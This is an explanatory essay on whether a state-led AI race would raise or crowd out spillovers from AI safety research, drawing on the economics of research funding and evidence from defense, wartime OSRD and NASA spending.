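# Would a State-Led AI Race Produce or Crowd Out Safety Research Spillovers?

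## What is being asked, and the terms needed

The question is whether a state-led AI race would increase or reduce spillovers from AI safety research, which is work on keeping AI systems from causing unintended harm. In a state-led AI race, rival governments direct, fund or control frontier AI development (work on the most capable models of the day) for strategic advantage. A spillover, in economics, is a benefit to people who neither paid for the research nor carried it out. Some of the research that governments funded in earlier technological contests, such as those over nuclear weapons and spaceflight, later produced spillovers.

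A state-led AI race may produce more safety research and still leave outsiders with less of it, so the question has two parts. A government that fears falling behind may well spend more on making AI systems controllable, since an unreliable military system endangers its owner first. In National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, signed in June 2026, President Trump told US security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Much safety research has the same aim. But a government in a race has reasons to keep its results from the rival state, and the usual ways of doing so also keep them from universities, allied governments and competing domestic firms.

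### Terms

Two branches of AI safety research matter most here. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability is research on what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be for systems more capable than people. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, treats alignment as an open research problem and quotes the AI company Anthropic, which says it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

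AI security means protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and protecting people from their misuse. It overlaps with AI safety (a model that ignores malicious instructions is both safer and more secure), but a government can spend a lot on one and little on the other. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in US policy away from safety and toward threats such as cyberattacks since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was rescinded. It is therefore hard to tell from a budget line labeled "AI safety and security" how much alignment research it pays for.

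A safety spillover is a safety result that developers, researchers or states outside the funded project can both obtain and use. For example, if a laboratory published a full description of a method for monitoring a model's internal activity, a group without access to the internals of any comparable model could obtain the description but make little use of it.

Public research spending crowds out private research when it causes firms to do less research than they otherwise would have, and crowds in private research when it causes them to do more. Suppose firms would have spent $100 million on research, but the government adds $50 million and they cut back to $80 million. The government has crowded out $20 million of private research, although total spending has still risen to $130 million. Both effects are hard to see in a growing industry because the comparison is with what firms would have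 spent without the public money. Private AI spending could rise every year of a race and still be lower than it would have been without the race.

Securitization here means moving a subject under security agencies and their rules, such as classification, clearances and restricted access. A government can securitize a subject or fund research on it without doing the other, so the effects of secrecy and money need separate treatment.

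### Why firms do too little research that others can use

The standard argument for public research funding comes largely from two economists connected with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. One of them, Richard Nelson, argued in 1959 that basic research makes possible a range of later inventions that is often large and impossible to predict, so its results should be open to everyone. In Nelson (2006), *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, he recalled having also argued in 1959 that universities and public laboratories are generally better places for basic research than business laboratories, because they are much more inclined to make their findings fully public.

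Arrow (1962) gave the more formal account in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He treated research as the production of information and found three reasons why competing firms would do too little of it.

One is risk. Nobody can predict the output of research from its inputs, and firms cannot insure themselves against failure, because an inventor whose losses were covered would have much less reason to succeed. Arrow compared this to fire insurance, which weakens the motive to prevent fires. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but he thought this an imperfect solution.

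Producers of information also have difficulty getting paid for it. Information costs little to copy, so any buyer can become a competing seller. Buyers also cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to buy it. Patents help only in part, because no patent office could keep track of everyone who benefits from a discovery. Arrow imagined a firm that discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. In principle, everyone who uses that property should pay the firm. So should a second inventor whom the discovery prompts to test related metals, and so should anyone who benefits from what the second inventor finds.

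The last reason is that a finding costs the same to produce whether one firm uses it or a thousand do. Once it exists, the efficient price is the cost of sharing it, which is often close to zero, so a discoverer who charged that price would earn almost nothing.

Arrow drew two conclusions from this, which correspond closely to the two halves of the question about an AI race. The first is that firms will do too little research, especially basic research, which is mainly used as an input to further research. The second is that, to the extent that a firm keeps the value of a finding for itself, society will make too little use of that finding. A state that pays for research and then classifies it deals with the underinvestment but recreates the underuse, because secrecy limits use of the findings as a price or a patent does in the private case.

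Neither economist wrote about AI safety, but extending the argument to it seems reasonable. If a company finds a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, much of the benefit goes to people whom another company's model would have harmed, and the company can't charge them for it. Much interpretability work is also basic research in Arrow's sense, since other researchers are the first to use its results. And the harms that safety research aims to prevent may be years away or never occur, which makes preventing them unusually hard to price.

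A fairly strong counterargument is that some safety research is profitable. Customers prefer a model that does what they intend, so a company can charge for making its model more dependable. On this view, underinvestment should be mild for work that visibly improves today's products, but severe for methods of catching rare failures and for work on systems that nobody has built yet. Companies may also lose less by publishing a safety result than by publishing a way to train stronger models, since a rival's accident can damage the whole industry. If so, safety research would be underfunded yet relatively open before a race begins, and secrecy would end more sharing than if companies already kept their results private.

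A market failure doesn't show that a government would do better. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that does not work for profit, would have to finance research, but that it would be hard for such a body to decide how much to spend and to get the money spent efficiently. He also cited his RAND colleague Charles Hitch, who had argued that government funders tend to avoid risky projects and centralize too much. Those biases are a problem in a field where nobody knows which approach will work. Arrow reasoned that researchers should try a wide variety of approaches at the start of an inquiry and drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in, basing each decision on everything learned so far. That requires information to flow freely between projects. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing research, acknowledged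 serious theoretical objections to public research funding but still accepted the general presumption that markets alone provide too little research.

Nelson himself later grew unhappy with the market-failure approach. He wrote that explaining public research only by saying that markets do it badly leaves out how scientific communities and universities work. The criticism applies with some force here, because the case for public funding mostly assumes a funder that publishes. What a security agency would do with the same money depends on how such agencies work, which the theory of markets doesn't explain.

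### Degrees of state leadership

Discussions of government control over AI often jump straight to nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, argues that the word hides the questions that matter: who holds the models, who may use them, and who decides on their release. Seizing a company is only the far end of a continuum. Four degrees are enough for most purposes:

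- **Purchasing.** Agencies buy access to models or commission particular pieces of work. The company keeps its models, its other customers and, unless the contract says otherwise, its freedom to publish.
- **Security review of private models.** Officials test models before release and may try to delay or restrict them. The company still owns everything, but the government now learns things about the models that outside researchers don't.
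- **Public-private partnership.** The state and companies share funding, facilities and decisions.
- **A single state project.** The government brings frontier development together under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this the extreme end of the spectrum.

The boundaries between these are blurry, and a government can do several at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) counts a public-private partnership as one possible form of a national project, alongside nationalizing companies and building a separate government project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a proposed US-led partnership with allies that would eventually absorb the private developers without banning their work, reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

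Arrow gives a partial reason to think that having fewer projects would weaken the incentive to do research. He compared an inventor who licenses a cost-saving invention to a competitive industry with a monopolist who invents for its own use. The inventor collects the saving on a large volume of sales (or, if the saving is very large, a full monopoly profit). The monopolist sells less and was already making a profit, so the invention adds only the difference between its new profit and its old one. In Arrow's model the monopolist always gains less. A state project doesn't maximize profit and would still have a foreign rival, so the result applies only loosely to it. The result applies better to a partnership whose member companies no longer compete.

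These degrees measure how much control the state has, not how secret the research is. A single state project could publish all its alignment research, while an ordinary purchase contract could forbid a company to discuss its findings. More control gives officials more power to restrict publication, and probably more occasions to use it, but doesn't determine whether they will.

In late 2026 the United States combines purchasing with a security review that is formally voluntary under Executive Order 14409, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to one model. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported in September that the administration still favors self-regulation. However, the director of national intelligence now leads its AI task force, the Super Intelligence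 Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). China practices what The Cairo Review calls "state steering," in which private firms build most of the leading models and the state shapes their work through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance.

### Keeping the quantities apart

Arguments about a race often slide from "governments will spend more" to "there will be more safety research for everyone". A simple identity separates the steps:

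*usable safety research = total research effort × share spent on safety × fraction of results outsiders can obtain and use*

Effort can be in any consistent unit, such as researcher-years or dollars adjusted for inflation. Here is an invented case:

| | Before the race | During the race |
|---|---|---|
| Total research effort | 100 | 300 |
| Share spent on safety | 3% | 2% |
| Safety research done | 3 | 6 |
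| Fraction outsiders can obtain and use | 50% | 20% |
| Usable safety research | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Total effort triples and safety work doubles, from 3 units to 6. But the share of safety work that outsiders can obtain and use falls from 50% to 20%, so they end up with a fifth less than before (1.2 units instead of 1.5). That share would have to stay at 25% or above to leave them no worse off.

Crowding out reduces the first factor. Suppose the 300 units consist of 250 from the government and 50 from companies that would otherwise have kept spending 100. Without crowding out, the total would have been 350 and outsiders would have had 1.4 units, which is more than 1.2 but still less than the original 1.5. In this example, loss of access does more damage than displaced private spending, but the order could easily reverse with other numbers.

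The identity is an accounting device that can give either answer depending on the inputs chosen, and the inputs above are not based on measurements. It also treats every unit of safety research as equally valuable and all outsiders as one group, though a result might reach an allied government but never a university. It doesn't measure how much safety research the world needs, either. In the example, non-safety work grows from 97 units to 294, so models would presumably advance faster and the 1.2 units of usable safety research would have more to cover.

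The three factors can also affect one another, so considering a change in one while holding the others fixed can mislead. If outsiders can use less of the research, later research everywhere has less to build on. Arrow expected restrictions on the flow of information to make research less efficient and therefore reduce its quantity too. But a company or state that can keep a safety result to itself captures more of its value and may then pay for more such work, so less openness could go with a larger share spent on safety. The historical evidence bears only indirectly on which effect is bigger, because nearly all of it measures patents, private research spending or productivity rather than safety.

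## Did defense research money add to private research or displace it?

Defense research money seems to have added to private research in the industries that received it, at least in the following year. The evidence is much weaker over longer periods and across the whole US economy. Whether defense money adds to private research or displaces it affects total research effort, the first factor in usable safety research.

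### How public money can raise or lower private spending

Imagine a firm that ranks its possible research projects by expected return and works down the list until the next project would earn less than the money for it costs. A government contract changes what the firm spends of its own money if it changes the returns on the remaining projects or the firm's cost of capital. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, used this model to organize 35 years of statistical studies. (R&D is research and development, where development means turning knowledge into new or improved products.)

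Defense contracts may crowd in private research, partly because research has large fixed costs. Once a contract has paid for a laboratory, or for engineers to learn a new technique, the firm can use both for its own projects that were not worth starting before. What the firm learns may also spread to others in the industry and make their projects more promising. Finally, firms may lack money for good projects because lenders find research hard to judge, and a government award can both supply cash and reassure outside investors.

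Defense contracts also give firms reason to think the government will probably buy the resulting product, and firms may then do research at their own expense to win those sales. The expected purchases, rather than the research money, cause this increase in private research.

Crowding out can happen because inputs are scarce. If the number of engineers in a field is fixed in the short run, a government can hire more of them only by taking them from private projects. It can also happen when the government pays for a project that a firm would have paid for itself. David and colleagues thought political pressure could make this fairly common, because officials who want a record of successes tend to pick projects that already look profitable. Firms without a contract may also leave a field if they expect the contractor to reach the market first.

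David and colleagues expected public research money to add to private research, on balance across a whole economy, under four conditions: the government employs a small share of researchers, the supply of researchers responds readily to demand, more of the public money goes to grants than to contracts, and returns fall slowly as firms do more research. A state-led AI race would probably weaken at least two of these conditions, because the government would employ a larger share of researchers and a security agency would be likely to buy research through contracts.

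### The older dispute

Economists have debated this question since the 1950s. In the 1980s, Frank Lichtenberg showed how easily a study could conclude that federal money increased private research when it did not. According to David and colleagues, his 1984 paper used data on US firms from 1967, 1972 and 1977. Firms with more federal research money also spent more of their own, but when he looked at changes within each firm, the relationship turned negative. This suggests that research-heavy firms had been winning more contracts. At the industry level, he estimated that each extra federal dollar displaced eight cents of private research.

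Lichtenberg's 1987 paper followed 187 firms from 1979 to 1984 and found that federal research money had no detectable effect on private research after controlling for the firms' sales to the government. A year later, he used the potential government contracts for each firm's products as an instrumental variable, meaning a source of variation in federal research money that should be related to private research only through that money. The estimated effect then became negative. David and colleagues saw this more as a sign that contracts had worked mainly by raising the returns firms expected, including from sales to the government, than as evidence of displacement. If they are right, private safety research in an AI race would depend heavily on whether agencies ask for safety when they buy models.

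The wider literature was divided too. David and colleagues sorted 33 sets of results by the level at which each study had looked:

| Level of study | Found displacement | All results |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, business lines and firms | 9 | 19 |
| Industries and whole economies | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 11 | 33 |

They declined to draw a general conclusion from the count, partly because broader studies tend to find that public funding increases private research even when it doesn't. A scientific advance can attract both public and private money to the same industry. Public spending can also raise researchers' pay, as Austan Goolsbee found in the United States, so companies spend more without getting more research.

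The dollar estimates differed just as much. Scott Wallsten found that US small-business research awards displaced private spending almost one for one, though he studied only 81 publicly traded firms. David Levy and Nestor Terleckyj found that a dollar of contract research increased private research by 27 cents, using data on the whole US economy from 1949 to 1981. An older result from Daniel Hamberg may be more relevant to a single state AI project. He found no statistically significant private response to defense contracts in aircraft and missiles, where those contracts paid for nearly 90% of research. David and colleagues noted that theory predicts a weak response when the government already pays for most of the work.

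### Using defense budgets to isolate the effect

Most of these studies had trouble establishing cause and effect because governments don't hand out research money at random. They may back industries that are already growing or rescue ones in decline, and either choice distorts a simple comparison.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, dealt with this by using predicted defense research spending as their instrument. Wars, elections and terrorist attacks change a country's defense research budget for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with the prospects of, say, its chemical industry. But a change in the budget affects some industries much more than others, since aerospace depends heavily on defense money and textiles hardly at all. So the economists multiplied each country's total defense research budget by a predicted share for each industry.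 They based the shares on US and French spending in the previous year, giving more weight to whichever country's patents were more like those of the country in question.

In their published paper, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen find that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. This is an elasticity (the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another) of a little over 0.5. The figures in the rest of this account come from the August 2020 revision of their 2019 working paper, which gives much more detail.

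The main dataset covers 26 industries in 26 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009. The preferred estimate of the elasticity is 0.518, with a standard error of 0.204. This gives a 95% range of roughly 0.12 to 0.92, so the elasticity is fairly certain to be positive, but its size is uncertain. A second dataset follows French firms from 1980 to 2015. The elasticity is 0.346 for French industries and 0.119 for individual firms, though the firm estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

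The industry figure may be larger because money given to one firm also prompts research at others. But when Moretti and colleagues looked at defense subsidies alone, the firm figure was larger (0.374, compared with 0.150 for industries), so the first comparison is weak evidence of spillovers between firms.

Expected weapons purchases could have produced the same pattern, as Lichtenberg's work suggests. Moretti and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis with military pay and with equipment purchases that involved no research. Neither predicted private research, which makes expected sales a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. A bigger problem may be that much of the variation in their instrument is between countries and years rather than between industries. They could not control for everything that happened in a given country in a given year, because the instrument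 then became too weak to use. If a government raised its defense budget and in the same year did something else that encouraged research, part of the estimated effect could be due to the other policy.

The data are limited evidence about a race for two reasons. If the Cold War ended in 1991, only 5 of the 23 years in the OECD data and 12 of the 36 years in the French data fall within it. Also, US defense research fell from over 0.8% of GDP in the late 1980s to 0.45% in 2001 before rising again, so the estimates partly reflect how companies respond to cuts in public money. They may respond more to cuts than to increases. In a study David and colleagues also reviewed, Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 firms and found that an extra federal dollar for energy research raised company spending by 6 cents, while a lost dollar reduced it by 44 cents over three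 years.

The other limit is that the main estimate counts as public research only what firms carry out with government money, so it would not cover a state AI project inside a government laboratory. When Moretti and colleagues added public money for universities and government laboratories as a control, it had no significant effect on private research.

#### The aerospace example

In 2002, the government funded $4,306 million of the US aerospace industry's research, including $3,026 million for defense, and firms funded $5,349 million themselves. Removing the defense money would have cut public funding by about 70%. Multiplying that by the elasticity of 0.518 gives a 36% fall in private research, or $1,948 million. So each defense dollar brought in about 64 cents of private research money.

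This calculation is rough because the elasticity was estimated from modest changes but is applied here to the loss of most of the budget. If the elasticity were exactly constant, the fall would be about $2.5 billion. Both figures extrapolate from an average across many industries, and nobody has observed aerospace without defense money.

#### Effects abroad and on productivity

Public research money in one country also seems to have raised private research in the same industry elsewhere. The elasticity ranged from about 0.15 to 0.91, depending on how Moretti and colleagues measured closeness between countries, and was statistically significant in all but one version. Private research abroad had no such effect, and in some versions firms did less research when similar foreign firms did more. Moretti and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because governments require publication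 or fund more basic research.

This is encouraging for spillovers, but foreign firms might spend more either because they have learned something useful or because they are afraid of falling behind. Only learning counts as a spillover here, and total spending can't separate the two motives. Productivity abroad also rose, which somewhat favors learning. The data also don't include the Soviet Union or China. The result mostly describes countries that traded freely and were often military allies, so it is weak evidence on whether research reaches a rival.

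The productivity gain at home was small. Economists usually measure productivity with total factor productivity (TFP), the output that measured labor and capital don't explain. US defense research rose from 0.45% to 0.60% of GDP after September 11, 2001, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Their main productivity estimate implies a return of about 10% a year on extra research, counting only short-term gains within the same industry.

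### The whole US economy since 1947

The December 2025 version of *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) reports a less favorable result for defense. Fieldhouse and Mertens collected the research budgets that Congress approved for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, starting with fiscal year 1947. Approved budgets are a better measure here than actual spending, which often follows years later, after firms have had time to react.

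They then read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why each large change had happened. Of 257 large changes, they set aside 46 that Congress had made in response to short-run economic conditions, such as a recession. (The count is still being revised; the February 2026 update of Fieldhouse and Mertens, *A Narrative Analysis of Federal Appropriations for Research and Development*, reports 218.) They treated the remaining changes as shocks and estimated how productivity and other outcomes had differed after a larger shock, for each quarter up to 15 years ahead. The estimates control for earlier trends in productivity, research, military spending news and the stock market. About 44 of the 74 years in the sample fall within the Cold War.

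Nondefense research had high returns. A shock large enough to raise the government's accumulated stock of research by 1% raised business productivity by about 0.2% after 8 to 15 years. Some of that gain came from extra public infrastructure, such as university buildings and roads. Excluding infrastructure, the gain was about 0.11%, which is an elasticity of 0.11. The government's research stock averages around 6% of GDP, so dividing 0.11 by 0.06 gives a return of roughly 180% a year before depreciation. Reliable estimates from different methods range from 140% to 210%.

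Fieldhouse and Mertens could not tell whether defense research raised or lowered productivity. Productivity rose somewhat between two and eight years after a shock to defense research funding, then fell, though the fall was mostly not statistically significant. Their estimates of the elasticity for defense research range from -0.13 to 0.20, none of them distinguishable from zero. The benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear, so these results are not evidence that there were none.

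Private research also responded differently to defense and nondefense shocks. Defense research first crowded in private research and later crowded it out. For each dollar added to the stock of defense research, the stock of private research rose by up to 85 cents after about five years, but later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. After a nondefense shock, private research rose by at most 20 cents per dollar.

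The 85-cent figure probably overstates the effect of defense money, since nondefense government research also rose by up to 93 cents after a defense shock, and purchases of military equipment rose by even more. The cause of the later reversal is unclear. Defense research budgets tended to fall back after about a decade, and Mansfield and Switzer's result suggests that firms respond strongly to cuts. If budget cuts caused the reversal, an AI race that ended abruptly could leave companies doing less research than if the race had never begun.

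Comparing defense with nondefense research doesn't isolate the effect of racing, because some nondefense research was also part of a race. Congress expanded NASA's budget in a contest with the Soviet Union, yet that budget counts as nondefense and made up the largest part of the nondefense increases in dollar terms. When Fieldhouse and Mertens used only NASA's budget changes, productivity rose by about as much as in their main estimate, but after a longer delay. The result also held when they excluded NASA, though the estimate was less precise. So money spent because of a state rivalry can produce large spillovers, at least when a civilian agency spends it.

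### How both results can be right

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from the different periods they cover. Moretti and colleagues looked at private spending one year after a change in public money. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found a positive private response in the early years, but it reversed well after that. Moretti and colleagues expected their estimates to understate the long-run benefits, but for defense the reversal is a reason to doubt this.

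The studies also differ in scope. Suppose a defense program leads aerospace firms to hire 1,000 engineers, 600 of whom leave car makers. An industry study records the growth in aerospace and can largely miss the loss in cars, while a study of the whole economy counts both. But an economy-wide study draws on only one country's history, and many other things affected US productivity between 1948 and 2021, so small effects are very hard to detect. The 10% return that Moretti and colleagues found would translate into an elasticity of about 0.006 in Fieldhouse and Mertens's framework. In one of their main specifications, they could exclude only values below -0.22 or above 0.39, so they could not have detected an effect that small.

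The kind of work funded probably matters most for AI safety. Up to 66 cents of each extra dollar of defense research went to development, while up to 32 cents of each extra nondefense dollar went to basic research and 20 cents to applied research. Basic research often has many later uses, as Nelson argued. Fieldhouse and Mertens also point to classification, but they did not separate the effect of secrecy from that of funding more development. Their results therefore don't show whether an open defense program, or a classified program of basic research, would have done better.

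If the same pattern held for AI, making one military model reliable would resemble development, while finding general ways to detect deception in models would be closer to basic research, though a government could call both safety research.

### Why the elasticity does not carry over to AI

It is tempting to take the elasticity of about 0.5 and apply it to AI. To get from percentages to dollars, the formula is:

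*extra private dollars per extra public dollar = elasticity × (private spending ÷ public spending)*

An elasticity of 0.5 means that private spending rises by 0.5% when public spending rises by 1%, so the dollar amounts depend on how large each budget was to begin with. In aerospace the two budgets were similar, and each extra public dollar came with 64 cents of private spending. At the average levels in the OECD data, private spending was nearly 12 times public spending, and the same elasticity gave $6. For French firms, the lower elasticity of 0.119 gave €0.85 per public euro.

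In AI, private spending is far larger than public spending, and the formula stops making sense. Here are some invented round numbers, all with an elasticity of 0.5:

| Case | Private spending | Public spending | Extra private dollars per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to US aerospace in 2002 | $5 billion | $4 billion | $0.63 |
| AI with a modest public program | $500 billion | $5 billion | $50 |
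| AI with a very small public program | $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $500 |
| AI mostly under a state project | $50 billion | $500 billion | $0.05 |

In the second case, an extra $5 billion of public money would supposedly bring in $250 billion from companies. The third case is even stranger, since cutting the public program by nine tenths would make each remaining dollar ten times as effective. No company would spend hundreds of billions of dollars because of a program worth 1% of its industry's budget.

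The formula can be unreliable even outside AI. Government money covered less than 2% of business research in Switzerland and Japan, according to Moretti and colleagues, and at that share the formula gives about $25 of private research per public dollar. An elasticity estimated across many industries describes the typical case in the data. It is a poor guide where public money is close to zero, because a 10% change there amounts to very little money.

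It is safer to apply the dollar responses from cases where public money was a substantial part of the total, and even those are rough guides. The estimates above range from a loss of about one private dollar per public dollar (Wallsten's small firms) to a gain of 85 cents (the early response in Fieldhouse and Mertens). At those rates, an extra $5 billion of public money would change $500 billion of private AI spending by at most about 1% in either direction. As long as companies pay for nearly all frontier development, crowding in or out would hardly change total AI research.

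Whether government money adds to private research or displaces it could matter a great deal for safety research, where private budgets are much smaller. Suppose companies spend $1 billion on safety research and the government adds $500 million. If the government money displaces private spending one for one, companies cut their own safety work in half and the total stays at $1 billion. If companies instead spend an extra 85 cents for each government dollar, the total rises to about $1.9 billion. That range is too wide to be much help in setting a budget, and no study has measured which result is closer to the truth for AI safety.

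Judging from the routes described at the start of this section, though, displacement is most likely for safety work that is already profitable. It is less likely for work on rare failures or future systems, where there is less private spending to displace. Crowding in depends more on the terms of the contract. A company that builds testing facilities with public money can use them for its own safety research even if the results are classified. The results can make competitors' own projects more worthwhile only if those competitors have access to them. A classified contract could therefore increase safety research at the company that holds it without increasing it elsewhere.

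## Did wartime and space-race research spread to civilian industry?

More private research spending doesn't guarantee that outsiders benefit, so this section looks at civilian patents, jobs and productivity. The two American programs that economists have measured best seem to have had different effects. After the Second World War, invention grew for decades in the places and fields where wartime research had been done, and most of the growth came from firms that had taken no part in that research. Space-race contracts made the industries that received them much bigger, but there is little sign that neighboring industries benefited.

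### The wartime research office

Before World War II, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which President Roosevelt created in 1941, paid firms and universities for work that included radar, mass-produced penicillin and early computing. OSRD and the committee it grew out of signed 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth about $9 billion in recent prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, almost twice the highest share during the Cold War.

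Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected data on all OSRD-funded inventions and traced what happened afterward in the same places and fields. Most of the figures below come from the September 2022 revision of their working paper of the same title (Gross and Sampat, 2020).

The study compares patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters that were more and less exposed to OSRD funding. A cluster is one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, and its exposure is the share of its patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. OSRD didn't choose contractors at random, so the comparison could mislead if it had picked places that were about to grow anyway. But patenting had followed the same trend in both groups before the war, and OSRD chose projects mainly for their use in the current war. For example, it put the atomic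 bomb ahead of advanced rockets because rockets looked like weapons for a later war.

Doubling a cluster's OSRD share, say from 5% to 10%, was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By then, the most exposed clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD work. In Middlesex County, where Harvard and MIT housed the main radar laboratories, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell almost to their prewar level. By 1965 they were more than ten times that level.

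Most of this growth didn't come from OSRD's contractors or from patents that cited OSRD patents. It was about the same in clusters that received a lot of government research money after the war as in those that received little. Gross and Sampat think the war work created a local pool of people and firms with experience in new technologies, which then attracted others. Firms moved in from other counties and fields, new firms started up, and the largest patent holder's share of each cluster's patents fell. Related technologies in the same county also gained, though less.

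If they are right, most of the benefit spread by means other than the documents that OSRD's contractors produced. An engineer who learned microwave techniques in a wartime laboratory could use them for the rest of a career without citing a wartime patent. That use wouldn't show up in citations, so the result is fairly good evidence that outsiders gained from more than documents, but weak evidence that the documents were useless.

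Wartime research was followed by more jobs as well as more patents. By 1980, counties that had done OSRD research related to a particular electrical industry had roughly 90% more employment in that industry than counties that had not. Doubling the OSRD share was also associated with 15% to 25% more new firms in related industries in the 1940s and 1950s, and more than twice as many by the 1970s. The size of the employment effect is less certain than its direction. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary of the 2020 draft, reported 60% to 65% more electronics and communications employment for each doubling of OSRD patents. The 2022 revision, which used the OSRD share instead, found that employment more than doubled. It also lacked prewar employment data for comparison.

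These numbers aren't necessarily a gain for the whole country, because some clusters may have grown at the expense of others. Patenting fell after the war in clusters with little OSRD work, and Gross and Sampat say they can't separate new jobs from jobs that moved. The gains also went entirely to the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s.

After the war, US patenting in the fields OSRD had funded most heavily rose over 40% relative to Britain and France, allowing for changes in each country's other fields. Relocation within the United States can't explain that gap. But inventors may have moved into electronics from other fields, and the comparison doesn't adjust for Cold War spending on electronics. It is therefore better evidence that the war changed what Americans invented than that they invented more overall.

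### The space race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States founded NASA the next year, and by 1966 the agency was spending 4.4% of the federal budget. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) estimated how this spending affected American manufacturing.

NASA looked for technologies in which American firms were already strong, and those firms might have grown anyway. To avoid this problem, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023 draft) defines space technology by what the Soviet Union was doing. It scores how closely the wording of each US patent from before 1958 matches declassified CIA estimates of Soviet space capabilities. If a county's electronics patents scored above the median, the paper treats its electronics industry as having worked on space-relevant technology before the race began.

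They then followed 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Two industries, transportation equipment and electronics, received nearly 90% of NASA's payments to manufacturing contractors. So they tested whether counties with the right earlier patents grew faster after 1958, especially in those two industries.

Wartime and space-race research did spread to civilian industry. In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the published article, Kantor said that places and industries with the right technology gained 35% to 50% in employment, output and capital relative to those without it. But other industries in the same county didn't gain, nor did neighboring counties. The space industries produced more because they had more workers and equipment, and their productivity didn't measurably rise.

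#### What changed between the draft and the published article

The estimated benefit fell sharply before publication. The 2023 draft described "meaningful economic effects" on the space industries and gave a fiscal multiplier of 1.6, meaning each dollar of NASA contracts raised local manufacturing output by $1.60. The published abstract calls the effects "only modest", and in the interview Whalley gave a multiplier of about 0.3, or 30 cents of extra output per dollar.

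The comparison with ordinary government spending also changed. The draft compared its multiplier of 1.6 with a typical local multiplier of 1.8 and concluded that NASA contracts worked about as well as other spending. A summary of the published article from Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares the published multiplier of 0.3 with 0.6 to 0.8 for general government spending, so NASA contracts now look clearly worse. Neither the interview nor the summary explains the revision. The multiplier is extra output divided by extra spending, so the economists must have lowered their estimate of extra output, raised their estimate of extra spending, or both. The finding on productivity did not change. The draft's 77% rate of return was based on the older output estimates, so it is no longer reliable.

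Any large purchase raises output somewhat, so a multiplier doesn't directly measure spillovers. Its change over time is more informative, because if other firms had been learning from NASA's contractors, the effect should have grown as they applied what they learned. Whalley said the effects were not much bigger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s and 1970s.

#### What a comparison between counties can miss

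Kantor and Whalley compare counties with NASA contracts to counties without them. This design is good at detecting spillovers that stay near the contractor but can barely detect those that spread evenly. If NASA's work on integrated circuits made every factory in the country 1% more productive, both groups of counties would gain 1%, and the difference between them would be zero. The draft also left out NASA's own research centers, its university grants, and any benefit to services or to other countries, so Kantor and Whalley described their estimates as a lower bound.

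This may explain why Fieldhouse and Mertens, who used changes in NASA's whole budget, found that national productivity eventually rose. Their result could include the spillovers that a county comparison misses. However, NASA's budget rose and fell sharply only once, so anything else that raised US productivity some years later could be mistaken for an effect of NASA spending.

Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025) are much more optimistic in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*. They used a network of over 7.5 million patents to estimate how much inventions in other fields relied on space patents, directly or through chains of citations, and put the result into a model of the US economy. For the 1960s, they estimate a long-run multiplier of 2.2 if future gains are discounted and 6.0 if they aren't.

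That estimate deserves less weight than the county evidence, because the model assumes that space technology feeds into other technology and uses the citations to estimate how strongly. The patents it labels "space" are those of the aerospace industry, which also makes ordinary aircraft. Their number relative to other patents peaked in the second quarter of 1960, a year before President Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing. Some of the effect that the model attributes to space activity probably came from the aircraft and missile industries of the 1950s.

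### Military spending and the whole economy

Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, avoided the problem of local comparisons by studying the whole country over 125 years. They predicted each economic series from the past values of all the series, then traced what tends to follow an unexpected rise in military spending. Most such studies use only a year or two of past values. The 2022 draft (Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2022), *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*) used up to 15 years, which matters because research can take that long to produce benefits.

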